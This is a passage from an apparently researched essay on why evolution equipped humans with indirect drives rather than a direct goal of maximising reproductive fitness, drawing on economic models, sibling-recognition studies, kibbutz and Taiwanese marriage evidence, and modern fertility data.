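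*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that an agent who fully understands how its actions affect reproduction does strictly better if it values only descendants than if it also values food or sex. When two options are close, an extra liking for food would sometimes lead the agent to choose the one that is worse for reproduction.

The case for drives therefore depends mostly on what a planner doesn't know or can't work out in time. Samuelson and Swinkels list some facts she would need about sex alone. A single encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, the figure varies with age and health, and uneven features in a partner sometimes indicate genetic damage that children could inherit. She would also have to combine these facts quickly enough to act on them. More brainpower would help, but large brains use a lot of energy, make childbirth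 more dangerous and take years to mature.

### Delegating choices to the individual

Economists study this problem with a model they usually apply to firms. The owner of a firm wants profit but knows less than the manager about its daily business, so the owner designs a contract that rewards the manager for using that knowledge well. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, treat evolution as the owner, the individual as the manager, and desires as the contract. In this metaphor, evolution "knows" whatever stayed the same long enough for selection to fit desires to it.

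In one example, a woman decides which foods to look for and where. She can observe how often each place yields each food, which changes too quickly for natural selection to adapt her to it. She can't observe how different diets affect the number of children she will have, but that relationship has stayed the same for many generations. If the strength of her desire for each diet exactly matches how much it contributes to reproduction, and she chooses the places herself, she makes the best choice available.

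Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, reached a similar result for an individual who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown odds. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the individual wants it. Genes set these numbers according to the offspring each outcome produces on average, and the individual discovers how often each option leads to each outcome. A simple rule of thumb can then find the best option without any beliefs about probabilities. Robson also showed the converse, that any rule that finds the best option whatever the odds must behave as though it contained this utility function.

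Robson and Robalino then ask why an individual should value food at all, when she could value offspring and watch which choices produced them. In their example, option A produces two children with probability ⅔ and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability ⅓ and one otherwise. A woman who tries each once, keeps whichever gave more children and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B one time in three. She then averages 1.56 children from the option she chose, compared with 1.67 for a woman born preferring A.

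The inborn preference leads to more children here because the example assumes A was also better for her ancestors. If a recent change in the climate had made B better, the woman born preferring A would average 1.33 children, while the one who experimented would still average 1.56.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary work. He discusses fast and frugal heuristics, which are simple rules for choosing that use very little information. If people mostly choose by such rules, genes may never have had to set a value for every outcome.

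### A taste that corrects a mistake

An inborn taste can help even a planner who already wants descendants. Suppose a meal of honey increases the number of children a woman will raise by an average of 3 thousandths, because the fat it produces helps her survive the winter. She doesn't know about winter fat and thinks the increase is only 1 thousandth. She correctly judges that the danger of reaching the honey reduces the number by 0.5, 2 or 4 thousandths, depending on the day.

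If fitness is her only goal, she goes on the safest day and stays home on the other two. Suppose she also has a taste for honey that counts in her decisions as much as 2 thousandths of a child. The table shows what she gains or loses on each day, in thousandths of a child.

| Danger of the trip | Direct goal only | Direct goal and taste | Both, after she learns the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | goes: +2.5 | goes: +2.5 | goes: +2.5 |
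| 2 | stays: 0 | goes: +1 | goes: +1 |
| 4 | stays: 0 | stays: 0 | goes: −1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The taste exactly makes up for her mistake, so she makes the best choice every day. But if she later learns what honey is worth and keeps the taste, she counts the benefit twice and takes a risk that isn't worth it.

Samuelson and Swinkels work with a more general version. An individual can accept or refuse an option, such as a meal, and either choice leads to success (surviving long enough to reproduce) with some probability. She has rough evidence about both probabilities. The crucial assumption is that she has to interpret all her evidence by the same rule, even though some of it is more reliable. Success is worth 1 to her, and selection can adjust *y*, the extra value she gets from the meal itself. She eats when

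*y* + (her estimated chance of success if she eats) − (her estimated chance if she refuses) > 0.

The best *y* leaves her undecided exactly when eating makes no difference to success on average. It is zero only if she already judges such close cases correctly. If she faces many kinds of situation, she would usually do so only by coincidence, so some liking or dislike for the meal itself will nearly always help.

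The strength of a desire therefore doesn't have to match the importance of its object. People who enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need a separate desire for courtship. Errors in easy decisions don't matter either, because a small change in *y* changes only close decisions. A woman could overestimate the value of food on average and still benefit from a stronger appetite, if she underestimated it in close decisions.

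A taste usually corrects only part of the damage, because mistakes are rarely as regular as the one about honey. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the chance of success after refusing is always ⅓, but the individual's estimates of it are worthless and fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance after accepting varies evenly between 0 and 1, and she knows it exactly. The best value of *y*, ⅓, raises her rate of success from 50 to about 52.5 per cent, while someone who knew both chances would reach about 55.6 per cent.

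The model explains temptation in the same way. A hunter can observe the dangers of today's hunt, but he can infer little from several good years about whether a famine is coming. His desire for meat should therefore push him only gently towards hunting, where his own judgement is fairly good, and much harder towards eating meat that is in front of him. In one numerical example, the best push is ⅛ of the value of success when the food is out of sight and ⅜ when it is at hand. Genes could produce the difference by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten. Many people find cashews easier to resist in the pantry than on the table, but this is an everyday observation, and the model was built partly to explain it.

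Fear may also depend on what people can safely learn. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. They compare it with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous the first time, but anyone who survives it learns to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp every day learns nothing from the safe crossings and has about a 31 per cent chance of dying within a year. An inborn fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful against snakes than against poisonous mushrooms.

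Samuelson and Swinkels, like Yudkowsky, doubt that selection could have supplied the missing knowledge instead. A mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, but even today's basic knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages.

The individual in their model still values success, however. Removing that value would make her choices worse, because her estimates usually contain some information. Under this model, a planner who wants descendants would benefit from wanting food as well, but not from losing the desire for descendants.

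### Combining ancestral and personal evidence

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people don't value offspring alone. In their model, ancestral experience has shaped desires to reflect lasting facts, such as that fatty food provides energy. The individual can't consult those facts, but she has separate evidence about her own surroundings, such as how much other food there is this season. If she knew both, she would need to value only offspring. Because she doesn't, the best design makes her also value the action itself, in this case eating fatty food, which pulls her towards what worked for her ancestors.

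Suppose the best number of portions of fatty food per day varies, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. Ancestral experience points to six portions and a woman's own evidence points to two. Both kinds of evidence are right on average, but the ancestral kind is three times as precise, so the best guess gives it three quarters of the weight:

¾ × 6 + ¼ × 2 = 5 portions.

She doesn't have to know any of this. If she wants offspring and also dislikes departing from six portions, and the dislike counts three times as much as the desire for offspring, she will choose five.

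In the model, someone with only the drive follows ancestral experience alone, and her average fitness loss is set at 1. Someone with only a direct fitness goal follows just her own evidence and loses 3 on average, while someone with both loses 0.75. In this case the drive is much better than the direct goal, but having both is better than having either alone.

Adding the direct goal helps less as the woman's own evidence gets worse. If ancestral experience is 30 times as precise as her evidence, the combination lowers the average loss only from 1 to about 0.97. When her evidence is useless, the best design gives no weight to offspring, and she just wants six portions. The model can therefore explain the lack of a direct goal only in people who knew almost nothing about how their choices affected reproduction.

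Rayo and Robson think the balance between inborn fear and individual judgment differs from one danger to another. A hiker on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although Rayo and Robson believe rivers pose the greater total danger because a hiker has to cross so many. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a bear, so they can safely rely on an inborn fear. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and only they can see the local conditions that make a particular crossing safe or dangerous.

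They accept that arrangements other than evolved desires could lead to the same choices. An organism could have inborn knowledge combined with a direct goal, or a fixed response to every possible situation, though they consider both unrealistic. Even within their model, an agent might not represent offspring separately, because desires about actions and circumstances could produce the same choices. They suggest that humans may have drives because of a harmless historical accident.

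A planner could instead value only fitness and treat her appetites as advice. Samuelson and Swinkels recommend something similar to modern readers. A pregnant woman who suddenly can't stand a food has some reason to suspect that it is harmful, since some of the foods that pregnant women reject contain toxins that can reach the fetus. But they doubt that people reasoned this way during human evolution. Someone who has never heard of natural selection has no reason to treat disgust as information about her ancestors, so the disgust has to work by putting her off the food.

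### When other people can read your motives

A planner with complete knowledge may still do badly if others can tell what she wants. Suppose a hunter has some dried meat that his neighbour could steal. The numbers below measure each man's reproductive success.

| What happens | Hunter | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour leaves the meat alone | 4 | 2 |
| The neighbour steals some and the hunter lets it go | 2 | 4 |
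| The neighbour steals some and the hunter fights | 1 | 0 |

A hunter who cares only about his fitness will let the theft go, since that leaves him with 2 and fighting leaves him with 1. If the neighbour knows this, he won't believe the hunter's threats and will steal the meat, however well the hunter understands the situation. A vengeful hunter, for whom revenge is worth an extra 1.5, prefers to fight because 1 + 1.5 is more than 2. A neighbour who can see this leaves his meat alone, so the vengeful hunter ends up with 4 without fighting.

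The advantage disappears if motives are completely hidden. The neighbour can then judge only by how common vengeful hunters are, and he steals if they make up less than half the population. Vengeful hunters get 1 from each theft while the others get 2, so vengefulness becomes rarer. If vengeful hunters are the majority, he leaves everyone's meat alone, and both kinds of hunter get 4.

If the neighbour can partly read motives, the result depends on how accurately he reads them. When one hunter in ten is vengeful, the neighbour gains by avoiding an angry-looking hunter only if appearances are right more than 90 per cent of the time. If they are right 95 per cent of the time for both kinds of hunter, the vengeful ones average 3.85 and the others 2.1. So vengefulness has trouble spreading while it is rare unless its signs are reliable and hard to fake. A fitness-minded hunter might also fight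 to protect his reputation if he expected to meet the same neighbour again, which would reduce the advantage of real anger.

In 1960 Thomas Schelling discussed the value of committing oneself to a way of deciding, and in 1987 and 1988 the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can provide such commitments. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2004) proves a much more general result. It assumes that players can see each other's motives perfectly and can vary their actions continuously, for example by working a little longer. In almost every such game, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias benefits its bearer because of how the other player responds. Selection will therefore not leave a population made up only of people who maximise their own success. Which direction of bias helps depends on the game. Where a little altruism raises fitness,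 a little spite may lower it.

An example with two foragers shows how a small bias can increase fitness. The food each gathers per hour is 12 units minus the total number of hours they both work. If both care only about food, which here stands for fitness, each works four hours and gathers 16 units. Suppose one of them also enjoys the work, and values an hour of that enjoyment as much as one unit of food. She works about 4.7 hours, which makes the patch less productive, so the other forager cuts back to about 3.7 hours. She gathers 17.1 units.

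If the other forager doesn't know about her enjoyment, he still works four hours. She works 4.5 hours and gathers 15.75 units, 0.25 less than she would have without the bias. With a tenth of the enjoyment, this loss falls a hundredfold, to 0.0025, but the gain when her enjoyment is visible only falls from 1.11 to 0.13. A small bias therefore does almost no harm when it is hidden, and its effect on other people can still be worth having.

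The bias does not necessarily benefit everyone. If selection could adjust both foragers' enjoyment, each would end up working 4.8 hours and gathering only about 11.5 units.

Heifetz and colleagues have no general result for motives that others can read only imperfectly, partly because such games can have many equilibria with conflicting implications. But they give one example in which people see each other's motives with some error and pure maximisers still fail to take over. The published version, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), therefore claims only that maximising one's own success "need not prevail" in these conditions.

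### Was a direct fitness goal a bad design?

Jacob Cannell, who proposed that simple inborn circuits can guide learned ones, thinks the direct goal would have been a mistake. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay mainly about AI, he writes that making humans pursue only inclusive genetic fitness would "by itself" probably have been "a stupid failure of a design". He gives his main reason in the comments. A brain has very limited resources, so writing a very complex goal into it precisely would be poor engineering, even for the purpose of achieving that goal. He thinks evolution relied on many overlapping mechanisms instead, so that each could fail in many individuals without endangering the species. (He also cites the size of the human population as evidence that the design worked, which is a separate argument.)

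The words "by itself" matter because the economic models support Cannell if the direct goal replaces the drives and the planner knows much less than ancestral experience could have taught her, but not if the goal is one desire among many. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, and in Rayo and Robson's, the best mind still gives some weight to reproduction as long as its own evidence is at all informative. Heifetz and colleagues likewise consider people who care about their own success plus something else.

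These models leave out the resources needed to represent the goal, so Cannell's point about limited resources could still be decisive. But the goal is not obviously very complex. Hamilton's weights can be stated in one sentence, and a count of surviving grandchildren is a fair approximation. Predicting which actions will raise the count is much harder, but planners already have to make difficult predictions about food and allies. Cannell argues that some people have explicitly wanted something close to fitness, including nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines and a hypothetical Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. If so, a human brain can represent a rough version of the goal, and only a precise version would take too many resources.

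Cannell accuses his opponents of the "naive engineer fallacy", his term for criticising one detail of evolution's solution while ignoring how well the whole thing works. The warning is fair, but a successful species can still have poor features, such as the blind spot in the vertebrate eye. A critic in the comments also points out that the more power an agent has to change its world, the more a proxy can diverge from what it used to accompany.

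Whether Cannell is right about ancestral humans depends on facts we can't get from these models. The nutritional value of fat probably stayed constant long enough for a taste for it to evolve, and people who lived together for years could probably tell which neighbours had bad tempers. But the planners in these models estimate how each choice affects reproduction, and nobody knows how often ancestral people did this or which way they tended to be wrong. If their estimates were nearly worthless, adding a direct goal to their drives would have helped very little, and using even slightly more energy or thinking time could have cancelled the benefit.

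## The indirect values that evolved instead

An animal with a drive doesn't have to estimate how its choices affect reproduction. If it runs short of salt, it wants salt, without needing to know how sodium affects its nerves or its reproduction.

### How a drive works

The appetite for salt has four main parts:

- a cue that the body can detect, here the taste of salt
- a response to the cue, here swallowing and wanting more
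- an adjustment to the body's state, so that a rat short of salt drinks brine it would normally refuse
- learning how to obtain the cue, such as the way to a salt lick

As with sweetness and fruit, genes can supply the first three, but each animal has to learn the fourth for itself. It uses whatever it learns to get the cue, so a deer that walks miles to a natural salt lick will walk just as readily to a salt block that a hunter has put out.

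Some drives also adjust to circumstances outside the body. A noise that a camper ignores at noon may frighten her at midnight.

Salt is an easy case because the tongue detects the useful substance itself. Relatedness is harder because organisms can't detect it directly, even though the fitness value of helping another individual depends on it under Hamilton's rule.

### Recognising brothers and sisters

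Other animals use indirect signs of kinship. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) describes two that Belding's ground squirrels use. When researchers moved newborns between litters, squirrels that grew up together showed little aggression towards each other as adults, whether or not they were related. But among females that grew up apart, sisters were less aggressive towards each other than unrelated females were. Later work suggests that the squirrels recognise these sisters by comparing scents.

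Sznycer and colleagues doubt that it would have been enough for human children to be told who their relatives are. The word "aunt" covers both a parent's sister and an uncle's wife. Parents' interests also differ from their children's. If a mother has two sons by one man and a daughter by another, she is equally related to all three, so selection favours her teaching them to treat each other equally. But each son is related to his brother by ½ and to his half-sister by only ¼.

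Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) point out in *The architecture of human kin detection* that a child could not learn which signs indicate kinship by trial and error either, because she would already have to know who her kin were. She soon feels full or sick after eating a new fruit, but she gets no comparable feedback after being generous to the wrong person.

They therefore proposed that humans evolved to use two cues. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Only the older of two siblings can see this, so the younger has to rely on the second cue, which is how many years the two live together while growing up.

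More than 600 people took part in the tests. In one, 154 people aged 16 to 21 reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Other participants rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked brother-sister sex and marriage among 19 kinds of wrongdoing.

The table shows how strongly years of living together correlated with each answer. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

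| Measure | Correlation without the newborn cue | Correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| Favours and kidney donation | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

The last row leaves out women because nearly all of them gave the highest possible ratings.

People without the newborn cue were more generous to a sibling, and more averse to incest, the longer they had lived with that sibling. The number of years made no clear difference for people with the cue. On an altruism scale from 0 to 16, people with the cue scored 8.5 on average and those without it scored 7.0. Without the cue, it took roughly 14 to 18 years of living together to produce the same feelings.

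The effects are moderate. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in altruism, and the rest depends on other things, presumably including the sibling's personality.

Lieberman and colleagues also studied people with older step or adoptive siblings, who knew they were not blood relatives. Years of living together still correlated with altruism (0.38) and, among men, with disgust (0.47). They conclude that the cues override what people believe, but these correlations come from 22 and 16 pairs, respectively. Among younger siblings in general, belief predicted altruism better than years of living together did (0.29 versus 0.12, each after controlling for the other). The conclusion is better supported for sexual aversion than for altruism.

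Family stability could explain the results without a special mechanism if siblings who live together longer also come from more stable families, but two checks count against this. Years of living with a sibling did not predict how generous people considered themselves in general, and they predicted moral opposition to incest only when the sibling was of the opposite sex.

A less obvious weakness is that the researchers didn't ask participants whether they remembered seeing their mother with the baby. They counted the cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling from birth and was certain that they had the same mother. The measure therefore depends partly on what participants believed about their kinship, although the two criteria together predicted altruism better than either did alone.

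Sznycer and colleagues repeated the altruism test in six studies and got usable answers from 802 people about 1,356 sibling relationships in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. The results again supported both cues. The most informative sample came from a village of about 600 people in Dominica, where most families grow their own food and many live close to relatives. Villagers said how willing they would be to give a sibling half their pay for the interview, to nurse the sibling through an illness, and to serve some of the sibling's jail sentence.

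The studies were not fully independent of the earlier work. Lieberman was one of the researchers, and the first Californian sample has the same age range and average age as the 2007 altruism sample, so some participants may be the same.

Seeing one's father with a newborn had no effect on altruism. Fathers are a less reliable cue because some men unknowingly raise another man's child. Sznycer and colleagues cite estimates that this happens to between 2 and 9 per cent of men in foraging populations.

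Other studies have had mixed results. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced siblings' relations more than genetic relatedness did. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* did not find the expected effect of living with an opposite-sex sibling, though its sample was small.

Lieberman and colleagues think the brain combines the cues into an unconscious estimate for each familiar person, which they call a kinship index, and uses it to control both generosity and sexual aversion. They point out that all four measures show the same pattern, and that the effects of the two cues don't simply add up. This suggests a single estimate, but two separate systems could also have evolved to give priority to the same cue.

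If the index exists, the brain represents something close to relatedness, but uses it only to adjust how a person feels. A man with a high index for his brother wants his brother to be safe and happy. He doesn't want the index itself to be high, and he may not care whether his brother has a fifth child.

### Unrelated children who grow up together

The Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that close contact in early childhood causes sexual aversion. If so, unrelated children who share a home should develop the aversion by mistake. The kibbutz children described earlier are the best-known evidence for this, but that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

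In the 1970s Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people from 211 kibbutzim. According to Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, only 14 of the couples came from the same peer group. (The abstract of Shepher's 1971 paper, as reproduced on PsychTable, an online catalogue, gives the number as zero.) John Hartung later reanalysed the data and found that the rate was close to what chance would produce, given how many other partners were available. For example, someone with eight opposite-sex peers among 1,600 possible partners would marry a peer by chance 0.5 per cent of the time, about the same rate as 14 out of 2,769.

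Marriage records don't show whom people wanted, either. Shor and Simchai (*Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, 2009) interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system. More than half had felt moderately or strongly attracted to at least one peer, and hardly any reported aversion. Only three had had a relationship with a peer. Many of the others feared that an affair would damage the group. Critics replied that people may exaggerate such feelings to please an interviewer. The study also did not compare attraction to peers with attraction to outsiders.

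A 2012 survey of 49 people by Lieberman and Thalma Lobel reached a different conclusion, but its results were also mixed. Men were less attracted to women they had lived with for longer, as Westermarck would expect, while women were more attracted to men they had lived with for longer. On a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), participants rated sex between a brother and sister at 3.8 and sex between two kibbutz classmates at 8.9.

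Shor thinks this gap reflects the taboo against incest, because kibbutz children spent more time with their peers than with their siblings. The newborn cue does not easily explain it, since the children lived apart from their parents and would seldom have seen their mother caring for a baby, though he mentions that they may have smelled traces of breastfeeding on her. He also disputes the common claim that kibbutzim encouraged romance between peers. Several earlier observers reported that kibbutzim strongly discouraged it.

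Families in Taiwan arranged what anthropologists call minor marriages, in which parents adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples in other arranged marriages. A study from Lebanon, summarised on PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* page, similarly found that marriages between the children of two brothers, who had often grown up in close contact, produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than other marriages between first cousins.

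But the Taiwanese marriages had other problems. Many families treated the adopted girls harshly, and neighbours looked down on the arrangement. Dwight Read adds that the children grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only around the time they had to consummate the marriage, so they may have been obeying the ordinary taboo against incest.

Researchers also disagree about when the contact has to happen. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total number of years siblings lived together mattered more than the age at which they began. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found support for an early sensitive period. Among men without the newborn cue, those within about three years of their sister's age were more averse to incest.

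Growing up together probably reduces attraction somewhat, since the effect appears even where families demanded marriage, but it doesn't seem to produce disgust reliably without help from a taboo. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found that in a large population sample, people's choices about which of two incestuous relationships to avoid closely matched the genetic costs, but it could not show whether culture was responsible.

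### Why there are many drives

Cosmides and Tooby have long argued that no single thing an animal can observe marks success in feeding, mating and parenting alike. A full stomach is a good sign that an animal has fed well, but not that it has chosen a fertile mate or kept its young warm. The number of surviving descendants would reflect success in all three, but it is settled too late to guide the animal's choices. Animals therefore need several standards of success.

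Even kindness needs more than one indirect value. McCullough and Pedersen (2013), in *The Evolution of Generosity*, discuss help between people who may later return it. In a standard model, selection can favour such help when the chance of meeting again is greater than the giver's loss in reproductive success divided by the receiver's gain. Suppose a hunter who shares meat loses 1 unit of reproductive success and the receiver gains 4. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours sharing with anyone related by more than ¼, such as a full sister. The model of returned favours also gives a threshold of ¼, but it applies to the chance of meeting again instead of relatedness.

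People need different cues to estimate these two chances. Seeing one's mother nurse a baby gives no information about whether a stranger will be around next month. McCullough and Pedersen suggest that a familiar accent might, because people who speak alike probably live near each other. They offer this only as an example of what could have evolved. They stress that the theory predicts when helping will increase fitness but not which feelings or cues will produce the help, so researchers have to find those out separately.

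Cosmides and Tooby (2013) describe the mind as full of specialised problem-solving systems, each with its own concepts and rules of inference. Each system switches on in response to cues from the part of life it deals with. On this view, people use different systems to reason about cheats than to reason about food.

Those who favour more general learning can accept that organisms need several standards of success without accepting that they need several kinds of reasoning. A single learning system could work out how to find fruit, win a partner and calm a baby, as long as inborn signals indicated when each had gone well. Byrnes describes the brain roughly this way, with a large part that learns from scratch and dozens of inborn drives that direct it. The argument about success in different parts of life therefore supports many values more strongly than it supports many kinds of reasoning.

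David Silver, Satinder Singh and two colleagues take a more radical position. They argue that an agent could develop every kind of intelligence by maximising a single numerical reward, which could be a weighted sum of several aims. Vamplew and colleagues reply that fixed weights can rule out the best compromise.

Suppose an animal can spend the day at a bush with 10 units of food and no water, at a spring with 10 units of water and no food, or at a marsh with 4 of each. It needs at least 3 of each to survive. If it weights food by *w* and water by 1 − *w*, the bush scores 10*w*, the spring 10(1 − *w*) and the marsh 4. Whatever *w* is, either the bush or the spring scores at least 5, so the animal never chooses the marsh, and it dies.

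It would choose correctly if each place's score were the smaller of its two amounts. That score is still a single number, so the example is evidence against fixed weights, not against using a single reward. Real drives avoid the problem by changing in strength. Thirst grows as the body loses water, and food becomes less appealing after a large meal.

### Conflicts and learned values

Drives also differ in urgency. Vamplew and colleagues note that pain requires an immediate response, while an animal can put off eating for hours or days. A woman who steps on a thorn on her way to lunch stops to pull it out, but if she is fleeing a fire, she keeps running.

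Many conflicts have no such obvious solution. A father whose baby cries at three in the morning wants both to sleep and to comfort her. His choice depends on how tired he is, how upset she sounds and whether anyone else is awake. He can still compare the two desires well enough to act.

People also come to value particular individuals through experience. Inborn detectors draw a baby towards faces in general, but within her first year she usually wants certain people and protests when they leave, even if an equally kind stranger is there. Such attachments may have evolved because an adult who has kept a child alive so far is likely to keep doing so. Once formed, they don't depend on that reason. A man who learns at forty that his brother was adopted will probably go on loving him, and a widow may miss her husband long after they could have had children.

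Learned values can also combine several drives. A woman may love a song because it is beautiful, because her friends sing it and because her mother sang it to her. Her genes could not have specified the song, and perhaps nobody else values it for quite the same reasons.

The evidence that particular values are adaptations varies greatly. It is very good for the taste for sweetness, since newborn babies already like sugar and biologists have identified the receptor that detects it. In cats, which live on meat, one of the genes for that receptor no longer works, and cats show no interest in sweets. Surveys provide reasonable support for the cues for recognising siblings, but nobody has found the brain circuit that would combine them.

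The evidence is much weaker for music. Darwin suggested it began as courtship. Others think it evolved to bond groups or soothe babies, while the psychologist Steven Pinker compared it to cheesecake, a pleasure people invented to stimulate tastes that had evolved for other purposes. Music does bring people together, but that doesn't show that it evolved to do so. As McCullough and Pedersen point out, elephant dung benefits dung beetles, but elephants did not evolve to defecate for the beetles' sake.

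### When the cues fail

A cue only has to coincide with reproductive success often enough for evolution to favor responding to it, so other organisms can exploit that response. Many birds treat any egg in their nest as their own, and cuckoos lay eggs in these birds' nests. After hatching, a common cuckoo chick pushes out the other eggs and chicks. Its foster parents may keep feeding it until it is several times their size.

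A bird that throws out suspicious eggs can lose more young than it saves. As an invented example, suppose cuckoos lay in 3 per cent of nests, and the parents lose three of their own young each time. A bird that always threw out the cuckoo's egg would save an average of 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 young per nest. If it also mistakenly threw out one of its own eggs in 10 per cent of the other nests, it would lose 0.97 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10. A bird that accepted every egg would therefore raise slightly more young. If cuckoos laid in 10 per cent of nests, the bird that rejects eggs would save 0.30 and lose only 0.09. Some hosts have evolved to reject odd-looking eggs, and some cuckoos have evolved eggs that resemble those of their hosts.

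Cues can also fail without anyone exploiting them. Males of one Australian jewel beetle species find females partly by their shiny brown, dimpled wing cases. They also try to mate with some discarded beer bottles, which have a similar colour and texture but are far larger. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a superstimulus.

Ice cream appeals to human tastes that evolved before it existed. Modern food can also fail to trigger a drive that people would now find useful. Yudkowsky, on Read the Sequences, notes that leaves and nuts reliably gave our ancestors micronutrients that bread lacks, yet bread doesn't taste worse to us without them. A separate craving for those nutrients would have been of little use to people who already got enough.

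Contraception can separate sex from reproduction almost completely. About 85 of every 100 couples who have regular sex without contraception conceive within a year, compared with fewer than one in 100 using a hormonal implant. A couple may choose the implant for this reason, but their desire for each other need not weaken, because it responds to touch, looks and affection, which the implant doesn't change.

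## Whether people now pursue reproduction more directly

Women today know that sex leads to babies, as many of their ancestors did, but they can also learn what inclusive genetic fitness is and can usually avoid having a baby until they want one. Few of their ancestors could do either. If ignorance was all that stopped people from pursuing fitness, many people should now be having as many children as they can raise.

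World fertility has fallen from nearly 5 births per woman in 1950 to about 2.25, according to the United Nations' 2024 estimates. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. The rate is about 1.6 in the United States, and in South Korea it was 0.75 in 2024. In a few African countries, such as Chad and Somalia, it is still around six.

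A low average number of children doesn't prove that people have stopped pursuing fitness, because two children with a good start in life might eventually produce more descendants than eight without one. Researchers have to follow families for several generations to check this.

### Counting children or studying minds

E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975) proposed a systematic study of the biological basis of social behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson seems to have used "biological basis" to mean the social and ecological causes that make behaviour evolve, not the psychological causes inside an individual. Researchers who applied the idea to people soon disagreed about whether they could leave out psychology.

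The biologist Richard Alexander expected people generally to behave in ways that raised their inclusive fitness, whatever their conscious aims. Anthropologists could test this by counting children. Turke and Betzig (1985) studied wealth, status and reproduction on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll whose 446 inhabitants sought wealth and high position whenever they could. If Alexander was right, those who gained them should have had more children. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) report that the available data from preindustrial societies consistently show this pattern. Researchers still use the approach. Hill (2024), for example, describes a theory that predicts when organisms should grow, breed and die if selection has maximised their genetic contribution.

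The anthropologist Donald Symons thought that counting children was the wrong method. A chief may have ten children because he wanted rank and several wives or because he wanted descendants, and the count would not show which. Symons argued that researchers should study the desires themselves and the conditions in which they evolved. Tooby and Cosmides also criticized colleagues who treated people as striving for fitness.

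In *Social versus reproductive success*, the demographer Daniel Vining (1986) reviewed evidence that in modern cities, people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. He found the opposite pattern only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and this was the group sociobiologists cited most often. He called the usual pattern the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. It was much less of a problem for Symons, who had no reason to expect ancient desires to lead people in modern cities to have many children.

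These tests can more easily provide evidence against people having a direct fitness goal than evidence for it. If people know how to have more descendants and can afford to, but still choose not to, they probably don't want more descendants very much.

### Following the descendants

In 1995 Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues published a study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. According to *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002), between 1990 and 1993 they gave a short interview to 7,107 men, a representative sample of the city, and a longer one to 1,325 of them. The men with the most children, more than twelve, had the most grandchildren, but the most common number of children was two. Men from large families had less education and lower incomes, but they did not have fewer children themselves.

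The study did not rule out that having fewer children could lead to more descendants in later generations. A couple with two children might make them rich, and the money might help the grandchildren and great-grandchildren have large families. Several theoretical models had predicted this.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the idea in Sweden. They were able to include 13,672 of the people born alive at Uppsala University Hospital from 1915 to 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009.

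Some descendants were still young, so the researchers estimated how many more children each would have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, which is ½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and so on, and added up the results. A granddaughter who could expect one more child would contribute ¼. The total includes only direct descendants, so it leaves out any help the person gave to nieces and nephews.

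The number of children people had correlated strongly with their long-term fitness (0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and the number of grandchildren correlated even more strongly (0.97). The relationship between children and long-term fitness was close to linear, with no sign of levelling off among the largest families. Yet people in the study had an average of 1.7 children, or 2.3 among those who had any.

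Small families did help the children in other ways. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more, and were much more likely to enter university. Some of these advantages lasted into the great-grandchildren's generation, but they did not lead to more descendants.

This was one cohort in a country with a generous welfare state. Family size was also not randomly assigned. Couples who could cope with eight children may have been more likely to have them, which would hide some of the disadvantage of large families. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder warn about this problem in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (2016), but still conclude that modern low fertility is unlikely to maximise fitness.

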